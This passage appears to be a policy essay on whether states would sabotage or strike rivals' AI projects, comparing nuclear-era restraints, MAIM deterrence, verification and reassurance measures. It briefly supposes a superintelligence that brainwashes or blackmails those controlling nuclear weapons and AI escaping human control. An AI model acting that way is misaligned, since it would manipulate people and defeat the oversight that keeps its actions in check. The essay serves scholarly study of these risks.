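The claim that there is a race has spread furthest among governments because it is the easiest for officials to accept. They can use it to justify spending, looser rules and export limits, all of which have other supporters. Officials who accept that winning is decisive have to believe a forecast about a technology that does not exist yet, and those who want to strike first have to accept a risk of war as well.

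Of the policies governments have adopted, export controls come closest to disabling a rival. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly to slow its military use of AI. The controls weaken a competitor without attacking it, and the exceptions for Nvidia suggest that the government does not think everything depends on who wins the competition.

The silence about attacking AI projects is harder to interpret. A newspaper reader in early 1954 knew that Truman had publicly rejected preventive war and that the Air Force had removed General Anderson for advocating it, but could not have known that officers at Anderson's old base were working on Project Control. Suppose there is an even chance that strikes on AI projects are being planned in secret, and that such planning would stay hidden nine times out of ten at this stage. Hearing nothing about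 it should then lower the estimate only from 50 per cent to about 47. Silence is better evidence that no government has adopted such a plan, because one that had decided to stop China's AI projects by force would probably have to move money, forces and allies noticeably. But a decision to sabotage them covertly might leave no more public trace than a study.

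## Whether the restraints of the nuclear era would hold for AI

Five things may have kept American leaders from attacking the Soviet Union: doubt that bombing would win the war, fear of retaliation, the objections of allies, revulsion at mass killing, and superiors who could dismiss an officer for advocating war. The table compares each restraint with its counterpart when one country considers attacking another's AI projects.

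| Restraint | Nuclear era | AI | Strength for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about success | Too few bombs, and no way to hold Western Europe | Sabotage may only delay a project, and copies of a model may survive | Similar |
| Fear of retaliation | No Soviet bomb until August 1949, serious danger by 1954 | The United States and China both have nuclear weapons | Stronger from the start, unless the attack is secret |
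| Allied objection | Bombers needed allied bases | Cyberattacks need no bases | Weaker |
| Revulsion at mass killing | Millions would have died | An attack on a data centre might kill nobody | Much weaker |
| Power to dismiss an advocate | The Air Force suspended General Anderson | Heads of AI companies do not answer to a president | Weaker for companies, unchanged for officers |

### Could superintelligence disarm a nuclear power?

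A country whose AI could disarm a nuclear power would have little reason to fear retaliation. Its rivals, expecting this, would have a strong reason to attack before it gained that ability. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes a hypothetical "wonder weapon" that would override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems.

In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon doubts that AI would let a state attack a nuclear-armed enemy and escape retaliation. The attacker would have to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could launch them, or build a nearly perfect defence against them. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to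 work, and nobody could test the whole attack beforehand.

Destroying every launcher in a first strike would be very difficult. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 200 launchers and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. If the chance for each launcher is 99.9 per cent, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 82 per cent, which still leaves nearly a one in five chance that at least one survives to destroy a city. The attacker would also have no reliable way to know which figure was right.

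The defender can make a disarming attack harder by using decoys, cutting command systems off from outside networks, or moving missile submarines into lakes where enemy vessels cannot follow. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb delivered another way. Fearon points out that smugglers bring in huge volumes of drugs despite great efforts to stop them, so a desperate government might smuggle in small nuclear devices. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences. A cyberattack on command systems would probably disable weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to bomb them or overthrow the government.

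Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons. But he thinks if we assume AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, we can't usefully discuss policy, because the only rational course would then be to destroy AI research everywhere at once. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

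Fearon's argument is most persuasive when a country has time to prepare. A sudden shift might leave it too little, although the leading country would also need time to turn an AI's designs into factories, weapons and trained forces. Some of his countermeasures are also frightening. Rivals that hid nuclear bombs in each other's cities would be very hard to disarm, but accidents and theft would be more likely.

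His argument also restrains only leaders who believe it. In the same Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for deterrence than how fast AGI is actually approaching. A government that wrongly thought a rival was about to disarm it might still attack.

### How far ahead a country would have to be

Even if a very advanced AI could disarm a nuclear power, a country might never get far enough ahead of its rivals to use one that way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that once an AI reaches a certain level, it can dominate any rival one level behind. But dominance may require a much larger gap, so that a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

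A country that is behind has several ways to stay close. It can train its own AI on the outputs of the leader's AI, or steal the leading model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would keep out the best-resourced governments. Catching up may also be easier than leading if each new advance takes more computing power than the last.

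An intelligence explosion could open a large gap between countries anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that very fast progress would make loss of control more likely, and that no country would have the advantage if control were lost. This is a good argument against racing, but it would not reassure a rival, because an AI that nobody controlled could threaten the rival too.

An article in Lawfare presents the dispute as a question of whether AGI would leave nuclear deterrence intact or undermine it. If deterrence survives, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and if it doesn't, AGI endangers everyone no matter who wins. Both are reasons not to race, but only the first is also a reason not to attack a country that is racing.

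### Whether states would fight over AI

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that AI would cause a preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless.

They also give reasons to worry that these restraints might not hold. States have started preventive wars before when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, and the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Leaders might take such a risk again if a rival's AI was clearly going through an intelligence explosion. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where China and the United States could already go to war. In a crisis, even an unfounded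 fear of a disarming strike could make a government quick to attack. A secret cyberattack could also leave one side confident in forces that no longer worked.

Disbelief in superintelligence is a temporary restraint, because a convincing demonstration could end it within weeks. Fear of retaliation should last longer, because until someone has superintelligence, a country whose data centres were attacked would still have all its nuclear weapons.

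But Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a state could expect to contain the results of a cyberattack or conventional strike, and that having these options might make an attack more likely. They cite a war game in which countries losing the AI race regularly attacked. This is weak evidence of how real leaders would act, because players in a game don't face the consequences of a real war.

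### Whether sabotage would deter

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies on the threat of such attacks to stop anyone from racing. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing a red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
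3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. Others believe it has the means to carry out its threat.
5. Others believe it has the will to do so.
6. The threatened cost is greater than the possible gain.
7. The other state responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis thinks the red line is MAIM's main problem. The proposed trigger, AI systems that design their successors without human researchers, comes so late that rivals may have no time to respond. The line is also blurred because AI helps a little more with AI research each year. A state could approach full automation without ever obviously crossing it. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this automation have arguably begun, since AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering.

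Inspections would make the line easier to monitor, and MAIM's proposers expect states to get them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect without inspections.

Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. If someone damages a model during training, its developers can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the United States and China commonly sabotage each other's AI projects, and both projects continue more slowly. A project that needs 24 months of work will still finish in just under four years if an attack every six months destroys three months of progress.

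A delay matters little to a government that hopes for global dominance, so Abecassis expects states to threaten targets other than AI. They would then rely on threats to make a rival suffer (punishment) rather than to make its project fail (denial), and threats of punishment are usually more likely to escalate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a similar problem if better security rules out cyberattacks and covert sabotage, because missiles might then be the only way to stop a project.

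In the 2025 post "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work", Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that governments have enough foresight to consider aggressive measures against a rival racing to build advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that national security officials will be aware of the stakes. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, MAIM will fail, but preventive war will also be less likely, because a government that does not see the danger will not fight to prevent it. The worst case may be a government that recognizes the danger so late that only violent measures are left.

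Abecassis would draw the red lines earlier, around the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Other countries could monitor these more easily, though earlier lines would delay some of AI's benefits. But the threatened attack would come long before any AI was dangerous. Such an attack would be hard to justify by Walzer's standard unless the target had first agreed to the limit and then broken it.

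### Sabotage, companies and counting

The nuclear taboo does not cover cyberattacks, and people are unlikely to feel much revulsion at an attack that kills nobody. The attacker may also be able to deny responsibility. A preventive war in 1950 would have needed public support, while a president could order covert sabotage without telling the public.

American law would do little to stop this. Patell and Guest point out that in 2011 the government argued that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities", so the 60-day legal limit did not apply. A 2014 bill to strengthen Congress's role defined a significant conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An attack with AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. For covert action, the president can sometimes restrict advance notice to eight congressional leaders, or give notice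 only afterwards.

Sabotage could also prevent a war, because a government that can quietly slow a rival's AI project has less need to bomb it. But sabotage is safer than bombing only if the victim does not retaliate with something worse, and the victim may be unable to tell whether an attack is meant to delay its AI or to prepare for an invasion.

Civilian control, the last restraint in the table, is weaker over private companies. The government can threaten a company's contracts or regulate it, but a president cannot remove its chief executive for proposing to disable every rival project. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people who controlled a superintelligence would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup much more likely. Civilian control could therefore fail just when a company became able to disable its rivals. But employees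 can resign or expose a dangerous plan more easily than officers under military discipline can.

Outsiders can make informed estimates of how much computing power a country has, as Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, explains in the Perry World House volume. But they cannot easily see who controls it, what it is being used for or how good the algorithms are. This uncertainty weakens restraint when it leads a government to assume the worst or both sides to believe they are ahead, but strengthens it when it makes an attacker doubt that an attack would work. A trained model is a set of files that someone can copy, so destroying the building that houses it may not eliminate the model. American officials faced a similar difficulty in 1964, when they could not be sure where all of China's nuclear plants were.

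Allies would have less power to stop an attack than they had in the nuclear era, but perhaps more to stop a race, because American chip companies depend on manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea and on a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. Allies may also want to use that power. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a state's allies would be gravely concerned if it let AI systems design their successors with little oversight, because a loss of control would threaten them as well.

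The restraints are therefore weakest against small, secret attacks and strongest against open war between nuclear powers. A war over AI is more likely to grow out of sabotage than to begin with the kind of massive first strike Anderson wanted.

### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

Patell and Guest identify two basic difficulties with an American promise of restraint. The promise has to hold through a huge increase in American power, which could make today's penalties trivial, and through changes in who governs and what they want.

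Spending money on peaceful gestures does not solve either problem. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by dominating its rivals. If it spends 10 now to look peaceful, the money is gone whatever it does later, so domination is still worth 100 more than restraint. It would willingly spend the 10 to avoid an attack while it was vulnerable. If it instead lost 10 only by breaking a promise of restraint, it would still gain 90 by breaking it. The promise restrains an aggressive government only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain, which may be enormous.

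The table sets out the main measures they consider.

| Measure | How it could reassure | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Regular talks give some evidence of American aims | Promises cost nothing to make |
| Appointing leaders with a record of restraint | Rivals can judge the people who would decide | Power may change them, and successors may differ |
| Writing respect for sovereignty into an AI's instructions | The AI should refuse to help attack a country's independence | Users may get around the instructions, or officials may remove them |
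| Limits built into AI chips | AI systems would lack the most threatening abilities | The technology may take years, and ordinary research could still produce weapons |
| More oversight of military force and secret weapons | An attack would carry a higher political price | Voters may forgive a successful attack, and new rules may hint at new weapons |
| Escrow | A third party would hold valuable assets that the United States would forfeit by attacking | The assets may be worth too little, or the United States may take them back by force |
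| "Active shields" | The weapons could fire only in response to an attack | Either side might deceive the sensors, and other weapons could still attack |
| Automatic penalties | A first strike would disable important American assets | A false alarm could set them off |

The last three are speculative, and Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent for automatic penalties. If a party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

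Under escrow, the most interesting of the three, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them. This would meet one of Einstein's objections to the Baruch Plan, because the United States would give up physical control of something valuable first.

A measure can help without removing all fear. In the earlier example, Chinese officials thought the United States was 80 per cent likely to use a decisive advantage against China, and put the overall danger at 36 per cent. If several measures together cut the 80 per cent to 40, the overall danger would fall to 18 per cent, which might be low enough to make an attack look too risky.

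*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes discouraging attacks by making the network of AI companies and facilities more resilient, an approach inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. This conflicts with MAIM, whose advocates treat hardened data centres as a sign of hostile intent. Protected missiles calmed the nuclear rivalry because they let each side retaliate. Protected data centres would have a similar effect if they let both countries keep pace, but would cause alarm if they let one country finish a superintelligence without interference.

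Sharing safety research would be easier. Rendall and colleagues note that no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing ways to control AI could likewise reduce the danger and signal a wish to cooperate. Sharing them would do less to ease the fear of domination, since a country that can control its AI can also use it against others.

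### The case for cooperation

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the American case for racing and argue that those assumptions count against it. If superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, rivals will see an American project as a threat to their survival. The United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know how far the project had got, or expected to win the race themselves. Rivals who did not understand superintelligence would not be racing, such a large project would be very hard to keep secret, and if rivals expected to win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Espionage adds to the problem, because the United States gains little from its lead if rivals can steal the research, and rivals have more reason to attack if they cannot.

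Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint has an expected payoff of 10p and racing has one of 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above one in nine.

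Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at a trust dilemma, after lowering the value of racing and raising the value of cooperation. Their final payoffs are 5 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone, so restraint is the better choice only if p, the probability that the rival holds back, is above one in three. In the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates of racing, racing is the better choice whatever the value of p. The same method of verification could be used in all three cases, but whether it was good enough would depend on how much leaders thought they could gain by cheating.

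Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification can be far from perfect and still be good enough. They expect satellites to spot the huge data centres a superintelligence project would need, and auditors, whistleblowers and devices on the chips to provide further checks. They also think such a project would be distinct enough from civilian AI for inspectors to check it without learning many military secrets. This last claim is the weakest part of their case because, as Abecassis points out, AI abilities tend to advance together, so a better programming model may also be a better AI researcher. More efficient algorithms could also eventually make large data centres unnecessary.

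As a partial remedy, Brundage proposes accounting for how a country uses nearly all of its large-scale computing power, so that little "dark compute" is left for a secret project. Inspectors would still need ways to confirm what the declared computers were doing, and Brundage wants much more research on this.

An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how important verification is. Suppose American leaders think a superintelligence they build has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. They also think that if they do not build one, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which they consider just as bad as an escape. They will therefore build it. An agreement would change their minds only if it brought the chance of China building one below 10 per cent.

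Katzke and Futerman hope that shared fear of a race would be enough to enforce an agreement. That may be optimistic, because each government is likely to trust its own safety measures more than its rival's. Brundage proposes penalties that range from withholding chips to threatening military action by a coalition. Such action would differ from a simple preventive strike because the target would have violated a defined standard. Baruch proposed much the same in 1946. Acheson objected that using force to punish a great power would probably mean war, and his objection still applies.

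### What officials, companies and researchers should say

In the nuclear era, the norm against preventive war constrained what governments said more than what they planned. A similar norm could be useful for AI, because hostile statements are often more informative than friendly ones. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that an American government is aggressive. If 80 per cent of aggressive governments and 90 per cent of peaceful ones would promise restraint, hearing that promise lowers the officials' estimate only to 47 per cent. If 50 per cent of aggressive governments and 10 per cent of peaceful ones would boast that America will dominate, hearing that boast raises the estimate from 50 to 83 per cent.

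Officials should therefore avoid describing victory in AI as the end of a rival government. They could also say what they would not do. Patell and Guest, for example, suggest a formal policy against first strikes. But a norm against all talk of force would make deterrence impossible, because a rival must be told where a red line is to respect it. A threat conditional on a specific act is less alarming than a boast like General Anderson's.

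Company leaders have more reason to speak carefully than their private status suggests, because foreign governments may treat their words as American policy. Katzke and Futerman say that Dario Amodei's call for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI would give China and Russia clear reason to worry. Critch advises companies not to plan to overpower their rivals at all. A norm that only stopped companies from talking about such plans could be worse than no norm, because a company might keep its plan and hide it. Companies should instead publish what they would do with an AI that gave them a decisive advantage, including who outside the company could stop them.

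Researchers need more freedom, since someone has to examine attacks and countermeasures before a crisis. To reduce misunderstanding, they can state whether they are analysing an attack or recommending one, and keep any conditions next to the conclusion, where a hurried reader or journalist is less likely to miss or omit them. They should also check claims about a rival's intentions against what the rival has said and done. A similar check of Szilard's words and actions would probably have kept him off the list of advocates of preventive war.
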